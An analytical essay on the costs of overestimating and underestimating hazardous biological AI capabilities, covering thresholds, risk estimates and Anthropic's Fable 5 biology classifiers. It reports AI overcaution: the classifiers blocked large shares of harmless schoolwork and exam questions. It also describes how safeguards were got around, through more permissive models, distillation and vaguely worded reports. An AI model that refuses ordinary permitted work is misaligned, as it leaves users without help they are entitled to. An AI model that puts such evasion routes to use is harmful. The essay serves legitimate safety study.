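# Overestimating and underestimating hazardous AI capabilities: what each error costs and how evaluators should trade them

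## The decision and the two ways to get it wrong

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone cause serious harm. This is difficult for biological and chemical weapons because good and bad uses overlap. A model that can plan an experiment and explain why the last one failed is valuable to people developing vaccines, but it could also help someone make a weapon. AI companies and some government institutes therefore test the most capable models before release, and the companies then decide how freely to make each one available. Because the evidence is indirect, they can treat a harmless model as dangerous or a dangerous one as harmless.

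After testing a model, a developer has roughly four options. It can release the model normally, release it with safeguards, give access only to vetted users (such as laboratories that have applied and passed a check), or keep it to itself. The main safeguards are classifiers, which are separate AI programs that read requests and answers in real time and block those that look dangerous. A government that tests a model considers the same options, though often it can only advise.

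Developers also mix these options. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes one model released in two forms that June: Fable 5 for everyone, with extra classifiers for biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5 for a small number of trusted partners, without the relevant safeguards. The company kept this arrangement in November, when *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invited biomedical research organisations to apply for the less restricted version. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model at the danger level it calls High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the level it calls Critical, it requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

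### What counts as hazardous

Developers set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards, and ask whether a model has reached them. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. The company's system cards, the test reports published with each model, label them CB-1 and CB-2.

A model reaches CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and deploy a chemical or biological weapon "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". It reaches CB-2, the threshold for new weapons, if it can replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing them. In Anthropic's footnotes to CB-2, the user is a team with, for example, millions of dollars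 and recent PhDs from leading programmes, which would otherwise have to recruit from a pool of perhaps hundreds of experts. The harm is on the scale of COVID-19 or worse, and the baseline is a world whose best AI models date from 2023. Anthropic (2026) revised the CB-2 threshold in May, so verdicts on novel weapons from before and after that revision are based on slightly different criteria.

Other developers set similar thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, a group of leading AI companies, collected its members' wordings as of May 2025 in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* and described the threshold they had in common.

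| Level | Who gets the help | What the help makes possible | Compared with | Nearest Anthropic threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, common threshold | People with limited scientific expertise | Obtaining, producing or deploying a biological threat | Other available resources | CB-1 |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 | CB-1 |
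| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or no one at all if the model can run the whole process through laboratory equipment | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or making a regulated or new one without human intervention | No baseline given | CB-2 |
| Google DeepMind, Critical Capability Level | An actor with few resources | A substantial increase in the ability to cause a mass-casualty event | No baseline given | CB-1 |

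OpenAI's two levels remain in use. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach. Google DeepMind has changed its levels more. Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened its definitions in September 2025, after the Forum made its list. In April 2026, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added a lower tier, the Tracked Capability Levels, for significant risks that may appear before a model reaches the critical level.

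Nearly all of these definitions depend on a word like "significantly" or "meaningful", and the Forum concedes that developers have no agreed meaning for it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the High level might describe a model that enables 0.01% of novices or one that enables all of them. The thresholds also have no set pass mark. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet say in advance, in highly specific detail, which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the company's latest CB-2 verdict but wanted to know what higher score would have reversed it. This vagueness makes errors harder to identify, because two evaluators can agree on everything a model can do and still disagree about whether a verdict was a mistake.

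### What the evaluators have to go on

Evaluators rely on four main kinds of evidence:

- **Question benchmarks** are sets of exam-like questions with known answers. One that Anthropic uses, the Virology Capabilities Test, includes questions about images.
- **Agent tasks** give the model tools and a job with many steps. In one, the model has to analyse and design RNA sequences, and Anthropic compares its results with those of 57 human specialists.
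- **Expert red-teaming** puts specialists in the attacker's place. They question the model at length and rate how much real help it gives.
- **Human uplift trials** compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet and other ordinary resources. The difference in how well they do is the uplift.

Much of this testing uses a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it.

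These methods differ greatly in cost. In *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, the biosecurity group SecureBio estimated that developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that an uplift study large enough to trust costs millions. It expects researchers to repeat uplift studies perhaps once a year, while new models come out much more often. It still ranks these studies above benchmarks as evidence, because the link between a benchmark score and what a person could do in a laboratory is poorly understood. Benchmarks can cheaply provide rule-out evidence. If a model does badly even though the testers worked hard at elicitation (the prompting, tools, computing budget and training that draw out its full ability), it probably lacks the knowledge in question. Rule-in evidence, which shows that a model does have a hazardous capability, is harder to get.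 The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to base a verdict on several tests together, but admits that the right combination is still unclear. Assessments for CB-2 rely more on the expensive methods. In *Review of the CB risk determination*, outside reviewers noted that Anthropic depended on human-intensive evaluations when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1.

No test on the list measures whether someone who wants to cause mass harm would succeed with the model and fail without it, which is the outcome that matters. Nobody can test this directly, because that would mean letting people build and use a weapon. Google called the harm estimates in its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, a safety assessment from November 2025, "highly uncertain" because it lacked historical and empirical data. Even an actual attack might not settle the question. SecureBio guesses that the first offenders will be people who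 were almost capable already and got a little extra help from AI, in which case investigators would struggle to prove that the help was decisive.

### Verdict against truth

Every verdict on a whole model or a single user request falls into one of the table's four cells.

| | Truly hazardous | Truly harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Treated as hazardous** | Correct alarm: safeguards are on where people need them | **False alarm** (false positive): safeguards block useful work, and later warnings carry less weight |
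| **Treated as safe** | **Miss** (false negative): a dangerous model goes out with weak safeguards, or a dangerous request gets an answer | Correct clearance: people use the model freely and lose nothing |

The rows refer to how evaluators treat a model, because evaluators often act before deciding whether it is hazardous. Anthropic has "conservatively treated" several models as having CB-1 capabilities while admitting it could not be fully confident either way. In 2026, OpenAI similarly announced that it could not rule out Critical cyberattack capabilities in a model. In the table, a developer that cannot rule out a danger and restricts the model has treated it as hazardous.

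People who study screening tests use three quantities, which an office email filter can illustrate. Suppose 1,000 emails arrive, of which 20 are fraudulent. The base rate, meaning how common bad cases are before any test, is 2%. The filter flags 18 of the 20 frauds, so its sensitivity, the share of bad cases that it catches, is 90%. It clears 931 of the 980 honest emails, so its specificity, the share of harmless cases that it clears, is 95%. It also flags the other 49 honest emails, so only 18 of its 67 alarms, or about 27%, are right. If 200 of the 1,000 emails were fraudulent, the same filter would flag 180 frauds and 40 honest emails, and about 82% of its alarms would be right. How far to believe an alarm therefore depends on the base rate as well as on the filter's sensitivity and specificity.

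The office can work out these figures because someone can check each email afterwards. Evaluators have no such stock of checked cases for whole AI models. If a developer restricts a model and no attack follows, the model may have been harmless, the restrictions may have worked, or nobody may have tried. A missed hazard can also stay hidden because nobody has tried to exploit it. Evaluators can estimate the sensitivity and specificity of their verdicts on models, but they cannot calculate them from past results.

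### When a wrong score becomes a wrong decision

An overestimate is an assessment that puts a model's ability too high. A false alarm is a decision to treat a harmless model as hazardous. People tend to confuse the two, but either can occur without the other.

An error in the estimate changes the decision only if it crosses the cut-off, the probability of hazard above which an evaluator recommends restrictions. The right cut-off depends on the costs of the two errors. Suppose it is 10%. A model does well on a benchmark, partly because the answers were in its training data, and the evaluator puts the probability of hazard at 60% when a sound reading of the evidence would give 30%. The recommendation is the same at either figure, but a much smaller overestimate, from 6% to 12%, would reverse it. Likewise, an evaluator who estimates 30% instead of 60% because of weak elicitation still recommends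 restrictions, while one who estimates 6% instead of 12% does not. Anthropic's practice is consistent with this. When a model seems to be past a threshold and the matching safeguards are already in place, the company may spend less time on determining whether the model has really crossed it.

False alarms also occur when nobody has overestimated anything. If an evaluator's probabilities are perfectly accurate and the cut-off is still 10%, four in five of the models rated at 20% are harmless, but all of them get restrictions. A low cut-off produces such false alarms by design, so a long run of them does not prove that the test results are too high.

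The threshold for adding safeguards in practice may also differ from the one in the published policy. Anthropic put extra biology classifiers on Claude Fable 5 although it judged that the underlying model fell short of CB-2. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* takes this as a sign that many real decisions fall in a grey area below the official thresholds, and proposes intermediate warning levels. The effect of an error depends on whether it changed the safeguards, which it can do without changing the official verdict.

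A wrong score can do damage even if it doesn't change the safeguards, because other decisions rely on it. Officials planning defences against an attack may read it, as may other developers, and the same company's evaluators rely on it a few months later. In September 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities because it was generally more capable than earlier models that the company had treated that way. The reasoning is sensible, but an error in the first verdict would carry over to each later model.

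### Errors about models and errors about requests

Once a developer releases a model with safeguards, classifiers screen every request, and each result can also be a false alarm or a miss. In Anthropic's own apps, a request that triggers Fable 5's extra classifiers automatically goes to a less capable model from the company's Opus line, and the user gets a notice. This transfer is called a fallback. Outside developers who use Fable 5 through its API get a refusal with a stated reason, unless they have set up their own fallback.

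Base rates matter far more here than in the email example. Suppose 100 out of a million biology requests are hazardous, and a classifier has 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. It catches 99 of the hazardous requests but also stops about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one in a hundred of the requests it stops is hazardous. The numbers are invented, but any classifier that screens for something very rare has the same problem. A developer can be right that a model is hazardous and still turn away thousands of people with ordinary questions.

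Something like this happened with Fable 5. Anthropic wrote at launch that it had prioritized the classifiers' robustness and coverage so it could release the model sooner, and that it would work on their precision afterwards. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two months later the company cut biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. The cut suggests that the original classifiers blocked a great deal of harmless work, but 85% is not a measured false-positive rate, because the looser classifiers may also let through a few requests they should stop. The cut is also not evidence of whether Anthropic had judged the model itself correctly.

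However, misjudging the model changes how much it helps to classify requests correctly. Even a perfect classifier prevents no harm if the model's answers would not have brought anyone closer to a weapon. If the developer has missed a real hazard, it has probably installed weak classifiers or none, so dangerous requests get through. Vetted access adds another source of error, because reviewers can reject an honest laboratory or admit a dishonest one.

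## What it costs to miss a hazardous capability

Wrongly clearing a dangerous model leads to harm only if several other things happen. The developer has to leave the model with weak safeguards or weak security because of the verdict, and someone who wants to cause mass harm has to get access to it. The model then has to raise that person's chance of success, and the person has to carry out an attack. The expected harm from a miss depends on how likely each step is as well as on how bad the attack would be.

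### From a wrong verdict to an attack

Evaluators have most influence over the first step, because developers base their safeguards on evaluation results. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explained that the company put its real-time biology classifiers only on models that it could not rule out as a meaningful help to attackers, which at the time meant only the Claude Opus 4 family. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) added that the 2025 safeguards were aimed mostly at novices. Tests had put those models well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. If the tests had underestimated the models, skilled users would have met little resistance.

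The expected cost per year is a product of four terms:

expected cost = *s* × *n* × *g* × *H*

Here *s* is the chance that the safeguards fail to stop a would-be attacker, *n* is the number of would-be attackers who turn to the model each year, *g* is how much the model raises their chance of success, and *H* is the harm from a successful attack. Suppose the safeguards fail half the time, one would-be attacker turns to the model every ten years, the model adds two percentage points to the chance of success, and an attack would kill a million people. The expected harm is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.02 × 1,000,000, or 1,000 deaths a year. Someone who looked only at *H* would put it at a million deaths, while someone who looked only at the other three terms, which multiply to one chance in a thousand each year, might ignore it.

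*n* can rise with *g*, because more people may try an attack if they hear that a model makes it easier. *H* varies greatly with the weapon, because a virus can spread far beyond its first victims, while a chemical does most of its damage near where it is released.

### GovAI's estimate

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the risk that up to five people, with no state or terrorist organisation directing them, make a virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The study, published by the research non-profit GovAI, multiplies six inputs. The table gives the central estimates, and an arrow marks an input that changes once AI reaches a specified level of ability.

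| Input | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share of those who could also manage the practical side undetected | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per million capable people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
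| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

To reach the specified level of ability, AI would have to meet two conditions. In one randomised trial, it would have to enable 10 percentage points more graduates to complete the laboratory work within three months. In another, graduates with AI would have to write attack plans that a panel of national-security judges rated satisfactory. Righetti assumes no safeguards in either case, so the result is close to the harm from missing the capability completely.

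For the PhDs without AI, multiplying 150,000 by 20% and 67% gives about 20,000 capable people. At 0.3 attempts per million people, they would make 0.006 attempts a year. The other two groups bring the total to about 0.008. One release in five causes an epidemic, so the yearly chance of one is about 0.16%.

Righetti's simulations, which vary the inputs, put the annual risk without AI at 0.15%, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%. With AI, the risk rises to 1.05%, with a range of 0.15% to almost 13%. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, and Righetti values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion. If AI also helped people find more dangerous viruses, the annual risk would be 1.3% and expected deaths would be 52,000 a year.

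These death figures are the medians of the simulations. The expected number of deaths is an average, which a few very deadly outcomes pull well above the median. Multiplying the central inputs gives about 4,000 deaths a year without AI, twice the published figure. Evaluators estimating the expected harm from a missed capability should therefore treat the published figures as low, given the inputs.

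On the central inputs, the PhDs account for about three-quarters of the risk without AI. With AI, the graduates account for about 60% of it, because there are more than a hundred times as many graduates as PhDs. Righetti assumed that better odds would attract more attempts, and so doubled the rate at which graduates and other people would try. Without that doubling, the central inputs give a risk of about 0.7% a year instead of 1.1%. The graduates' laboratory success rate and their rate of attempts also multiply each other. Raising only their success rate to 10% leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising only their rate of attempts to one per million leaves them below 33,000, but doing both raises them above 100,000.

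The rate of attempts is also one of the least certain inputs. Righetti counted about two cases in 30 years in which someone with a science degree might have turned to an epidemic weapon if they could have made one. Comparing that rate with those of rare crimes, such as attempts to assassinate US presidents, gave a range of 0.03 to 3 attempts per million for the PhDs. Most of the uncertainty in the baseline comes from that range and from the small chance of an extremely deadly epidemic, and better tests of AI models would not narrow down either one.

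Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) reviewed the calculation. Their medians were 0.1% a year without AI and 0.6% with it. Righetti had shown them a draft containing the estimates, which may have influenced their answers. Even so, some reviewers' ranges did not overlap. The study leaves out states, larger groups, chemical weapons and agents that do not spread from person to person, so Righetti suggests reading it as a lower bound on the biological risk from such a model.

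### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark on troubleshooting laboratory work.

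The experts also considered a world in which AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. They put the risk there at 1.25%, or 0.4% with three safeguards: closed model weights, protection against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), and laws that make DNA suppliers screen customers and orders. The difference of 0.85 percentage points is a rough upper limit on the risk added by missing the capability in that world, because a developer that misjudges its model would omit only its own safeguards, and the screening laws do not depend on its assessment.

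Most of the experts did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' forecasts implied that the yearly risk was already 1.5%. But later that year, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed a separate panel of 77 people for the same institute (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*), and the panel's median estimate was still 0.3%. The two panels may have disagreed, or people may find a benchmark result more alarming as a hypothetical than after it has happened.

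Parry and colleagues asked their panel again after a laboratory trial found no significant benefit to novices from mid-2025 models. Of the 65 who answered, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. The median would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. These medians don't show how much the panel disagreed. The middle half of the first answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

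| Forecast | Event | Without the AI ability | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Lone attackers cause an epidemic with over 10,000 deaths | 0.15% a year | 1.05% a year |
| Righetti's reviewers | The same | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% if AI matches top virologists |
| Parry and colleagues | Human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3%, then 0.2% after the trial | 0.7% if AI makes novices five times as likely to succeed |

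The central estimates of the increase all lie between about 0.4 and 1.2 percentage points a year. I would not read much into the agreement, because Righetti drew on the institute's survey and the institute recommended the superforecasters who reviewed the calculation. The last survey also counts laboratory accidents, so its baseline includes more than the risk of attack.

### How long a miss lasts

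A yearly risk adds up until the mistake is corrected. A hosted model runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can add classifiers, restrict access or withdraw the model when it finds the error. If it has published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy them and run the model privately. The developer can't recall those copies or make their owners install safeguards. It has the same problem if someone steals the weights, which is why weak security belongs in the first step alongside weak safeguards.

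Hosting a model doesn't make a miss completely reversible. People keep what they have learned from the model even if the developer later restricts it. Bans don't always hold either. An operator whose accounts Anthropic banned in May 2026 was back within days. Other developers can also copy a hosted model's abilities by training their own model on its answers, which is called distillation. The original safeguards don't carry over, and Anthropic found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biology even if the copied answers contain little about the subject.

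A miss also does less harm if equally capable models are already available. An attacker who could get the same help elsewhere gains almost nothing from one more model, so *g* in the formula is close to zero. But the attacker has to be able to get that help just as easily from the alternative. An equally capable model behind strong classifiers is not much of a substitute, while a slightly weaker one with no safeguards may be.

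The extra risk from a missed capability lasts until the developer corrects the mistake or an equally capable and equally unprotected model appears, whichever comes first. Using Righetti's figure of 12,000 extra deaths a year, a developer that fixes a hosted model after three months has added 3,000 expected deaths. A developer that publishes weights two years before anyone else reaches that level has added 24,000. If it publishes them a week after a rival published the weights of an equally capable model, it has added almost none.

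If five developers release equally dangerous models in the same month, each can correctly say that its own model made little difference, although together they created the whole risk. Comparing a model with its rivals is the right way to estimate the harm from one developer's decision, but a government setting rules for all developers should count the full harm.

### Is a miss really so much worse?

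SecureBio holds, without giving figures, that in biology the harm from wrongly ruling out a danger is "much, much higher" than the harm from wrongly finding one. It argues that certainty may come only after a catastrophic attack, whereas in a field such as drug approval, a missed result does limited damage.

Righetti estimates that a model that has really reached the specified level would cause roughly $100 billion in damage a year, with a range from $10 billion to $1 trillion. Even at the bottom of that range, a false alarm would have to waste $10 billion a year to cost as much as a miss. This supports SecureBio's position, but only for a model that is well past the threshold, has no effective safeguards and is the first of its kind. Missing a model that barely crosses the threshold a month after its rivals could do little damage.

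Critics dispute the probabilities more than the harm. Peppin and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, concluded that the available scientific evidence did not support the popular concerns. They wanted researchers to analyse the whole chain, including access to materials, specialised skills and laboratory facilities, instead of testing only what AI models know about biology. Righetti's study does roughly that. It assumes that most people would fail in the laboratory, that many of the rest would fail outside it, and that four in five releases would fizzle out, and it still reaches about 1% a year. Its weakest inputs are expert judgements, though, so it does more to provide the method Peppin and colleagues wanted than the evidence they found lacking.

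Since 2024, Anthropic has run uplift trials in which participants had up to two days to plan how they would acquire a biological weapon. Biodefence experts gave plans written with unsafeguarded Claude 4 models much higher scores than plans written with only the internet, and found substantially fewer critical failures in them. A similar experiment with 2023 models had found no significant difference. These trials tested only written plans, however, and the later laboratory trial found no such benefit in practical work. Mid-2025 models apparently helped people more with planning than with laboratory work. SecureBio cautions that a trial with the wrong participants or tasks can look like proof of safety even though it could never have detected the risk.

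The critics' strongest point is about hands-on skill. Much laboratory knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it through practice and struggle to put it into words. Anthropic replies with a small 2024 trial in which everyone did surprisingly well at basic laboratory tasks, including the people who had only the internet. I find this reply weak because the trial had eight participants and easy tasks, and if novices do well without AI, AI has less to add. In the larger trial, only about 7% of the internet-only group completed the three core tasks, which suggests that skill is a serious barrier.

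Righetti estimates that about a third of would-be attackers who put in a month's work would still be trying after three months, and 8% after a year. An AI model would therefore change little if it helped only very patient people, and much more if it let people succeed before they lost interest. A trial lasting a few weeks is a reasonable test of whether a model lets people succeed that quickly.

Anthropic argues that cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have made materials less of a barrier. Righetti's central estimate is that about a quarter of graduates who could do the laboratory work would also overcome the practical obstacles. The median expert in the institute's survey was more pessimistic about one of those obstacles, estimating that only about 10% of graduates would overcome it, but that question covered all graduates, not just those who could do the laboratory work.

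The historical record also looks reassuring, because no terrorist has caused an epidemic. According to figures Righetti cites, biological terrorism killed nine people between 1970 and 2019, five of them in the 2001 anthrax letter attacks in the United States. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction and turned to the nerve gas sarin after failing several times with biological agents. Al-Qaeda and ISIS steered their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person.

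One reply is that the record shows how hard such attacks have been, and a capable model might make them easier. Another is that public records miss attempts. They show about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it. The record is also too short to show how likely an attack is. If the chance of an epidemic attack were 0.15% a year, the chance of seeing none in 50 years would be about 93%. Even at 1% a year, the chance of seeing none in a decade would be about 90%.

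### What is known of actual attempts

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report described five cases in which people might have been using its products to develop biological weapons. As far as Anthropic knew, no company had published such evidence about its own products before. All five cases involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that any of them meant harm.

The first two cases concerned research that could make viruses more dangerous. In one, a classifier blocked a grant application for work that civilian researchers planned to do on a mosquito-borne virus at a military institute. Anthropic's investigators traced it to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to AI models. The platform's developers were using other companies' more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. In the other case, a researcher spent weeks with Claude on plans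 to study how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models confined the work to its weakest models, which the company judged had mostly given clerical help with data analysis and study design.

Safeguards made less difference in the other three cases. In about an hour, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox. The classifiers let it through because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Two other researchers, both in state-supported programmes, worked on venoms and toxins with largely medical aims. One asked Claude to keep the descriptions of the agents vague in progress reports. The classifiers hardly interfered with either project because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons.

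The New York Times reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Anthropic could not tell whether the research was legitimate and chose caution because missing malicious activity could have severe consequences. The headline is stronger than the evidence, since Anthropic writes that the cases do not show an imminent threat. When it checked 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

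The five cases are better evidence about access than about attacks. They show that skilled people will go to some trouble to use a restricted model, and that some will switch to another company's model when the first one refuses. They provide almost no evidence about Righetti's lone attackers, because these scientists already had training and institutions behind them. The relevant threshold for scientists like these is CB-2, which concerns scarce expertise. Failing to detect that a model has crossed it could matter even if novices gained nothing from the model.

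A mistake at Anthropic gave a rough idea of what people do without safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biology classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and converse with models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Many of the vendors that hired them lacked screening that could stop even a low-skilled attacker.

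Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from the company's own teams, 378 came from deliberate red-teaming, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations had possible dual uses.

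This is good evidence that casual misuse was not widespread, provided Sonnet 5 missed little. It says less about attackers, because even if all 50,000 contractors were as likely to attempt an attack as Righetti's biology PhDs, the chance of finding an attacker among them in eleven months would be about 1 in 70. Anthropic nevertheless raised its assessment of the risk that its models had posed in February 2026 from "very low" to "low", and said the discovery made other unknown gaps more likely.

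The episode also shows how slowly a developer can notice a reversible mistake. The setting that turned off the classifiers had also turned off logging, so the gap lasted eleven months. In a separate incident on the same platforms, a few contractors obtained access to models outside their assigned work, and that access stayed open for several weeks. One of the models was Claude Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable, which ran without biology classifiers for about two weeks of that time. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the warning came from outside the company.

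## What it costs to raise a false alarm

A false alarm starts to harm people on the day the restrictions take effect, whereas a miss may do no harm for years. Each person usually loses little, perhaps a better explanation of a blood test, but the losses add up across a popular model's many users. Patients and students go without ordinary answers. Biologists and biodefence researchers have to use weaker models, and developers delay products or lose customers. The public may also become less safe if frustrated users move to models with fewer safeguards, or if people take later warnings less seriously.

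Most of these costs came up when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The clear false alarms were about individual requests. The alarm about the model itself was not clearly false, because Anthropic thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help a well-resourced attacker, even though it placed the model just short of CB-2.

### Blocking biology to release sooner

Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of weapons-related questions. For Fable 5, the company added classifiers that sent almost all biology questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company did this deliberately, knowing that the many false positives it expected would frustrate people with legitimate questions. Waiting until the safeguards were much better would have delayed the model by "weeks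 or months".

The drug-industry publication pharmaphorum reported a backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting of questions in *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quoted Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, as calling the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

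Releasing Fable 5 early with broad classifiers gave programmers and most other users a stronger model sooner and left biologists roughly where a delay would have. After a fallback, biologists got answers from Opus 4.8, the model they would have kept using if Anthropic had held Fable 5 back. They were worse off only compared with a release that had precise classifiers, which Anthropic did not have yet. The early release also gave attackers an earlier chance to get at the model, so it made sense only if the broad classifiers caught nearly everything dangerous.

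Releasing Fable 5 with broad blocking, instead of waiting for a better biology classifier, gave the public about 39 extra days with the model, if the classifier Anthropic introduced on August 6 is the one it would have waited for. Fable 5 came out on June 9, 58 days before that classifier, but was unavailable for about 19 of those days. Anthropic withdrew it on June 12 because of US export controls, as the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported on July 1 that access had returned.

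### How much use the safeguards affected

Published figures for the share of use affected range from under 5% to nearly 100% because they cover different kinds of use. For ordinary use, Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. Outside testers looked at particular tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collected results from several of them, including the evaluation firms Artificial Analysis and Vals AI. A small independent test, the *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, used questions from a standard set of academic exams.

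| Tester | Share affected | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Under 5% | Sessions with a fallback for any reason |
| Artificial Analysis | About 8% | Tasks in an index of ten general tests |
| Agents' Last Exam | About 35% | Long practical tasks |
| False-Positive Measurement | 36% | 120 exam questions, half of them in biology, chemistry and medicine |
| Vals AI | Nearly 100% | Biology and cybersecurity questions |

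Anthropic's figure is the best guide to overall use, because only the company sees all the traffic. The figure also includes fallbacks for cybersecurity and other topics, so biology is only part of the 5%. The share is small because most people did not ask about biology, but those who did ran into the near-total blocking that Vals AI found.

Goldman reports a still smaller Anthropic estimate, 0.03% of traffic, for a separate restriction on using Fable 5 to develop other AI models.

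The exam test gives the most detail about what the classifiers blocked. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were each given 15 questions in each of eight subjects. Opus answered all 120. Fable 5's classifiers blocked 43, including one about natural selection in giraffes. They blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, 11 in virology, nine in college chemistry and eight in college medicine, but none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security.

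The classifiers blocked 43 of the 60 questions in the four biology, chemistry and medical subjects, though none of the questions posed any danger. This result is firmer than the one the write-up emphasizes, that the classifiers blocked school biology more often than virology. Each subject had only 15 questions, so that gap of four questions could be chance.

A customer who looked only at Fable 5's overall score would not have known that the model was nearly useless for biology. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and the model dropped from second place to 94th.

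### The August revision

Anthropic cut biology fallbacks by about 85% by revising its classifier. Staff rewrote the classifier's constitution, the rules that separate restricted requests from permitted ones, and described harmless uses in detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, wrote new training data based on the rules, and retrained the classifier. Anthropic told users to expect far fewer fallbacks on questions about symptoms, test results and schoolwork, and promised healthcare professionals more help with clinical tasks.

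At launch, the classifier had a wide safety margin, so it also blocked requests that were almost certainly harmless. The revision narrowed the margin but did not remove it. Dual-use work, which could help either a medical researcher or an attacker, still went to an Opus model, by then Opus 5. This work included virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, and the advice was the same when it updated its help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, in the autumn.

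Anthropic has described the 85% figure in two ways. In August, it said all biology-related fallbacks had dropped by 85%. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applied the figure to fallbacks on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Both can be true if such requests made up nearly all of the original fallbacks. The second description matters more to a working biologist, because it could be true even if the revision unblocked no research questions.

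There is little published evidence that misses did not rise. In August, Anthropic wrote that it had checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but it did not say how often. In its September announcement, it described outside stress tests of the cybersecurity safeguards, but for biology it gave only an assurance that protection remains robust.

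A miss rate would be more precise than "generally." A classifier that misses one dangerous request in a hundred and one that misses one in a thousand both generally trigger, but the first lets through ten times as many. Telling them apart takes a large test, because a classifier that catches all 300 dangerous requests in a test could still have a true miss rate as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

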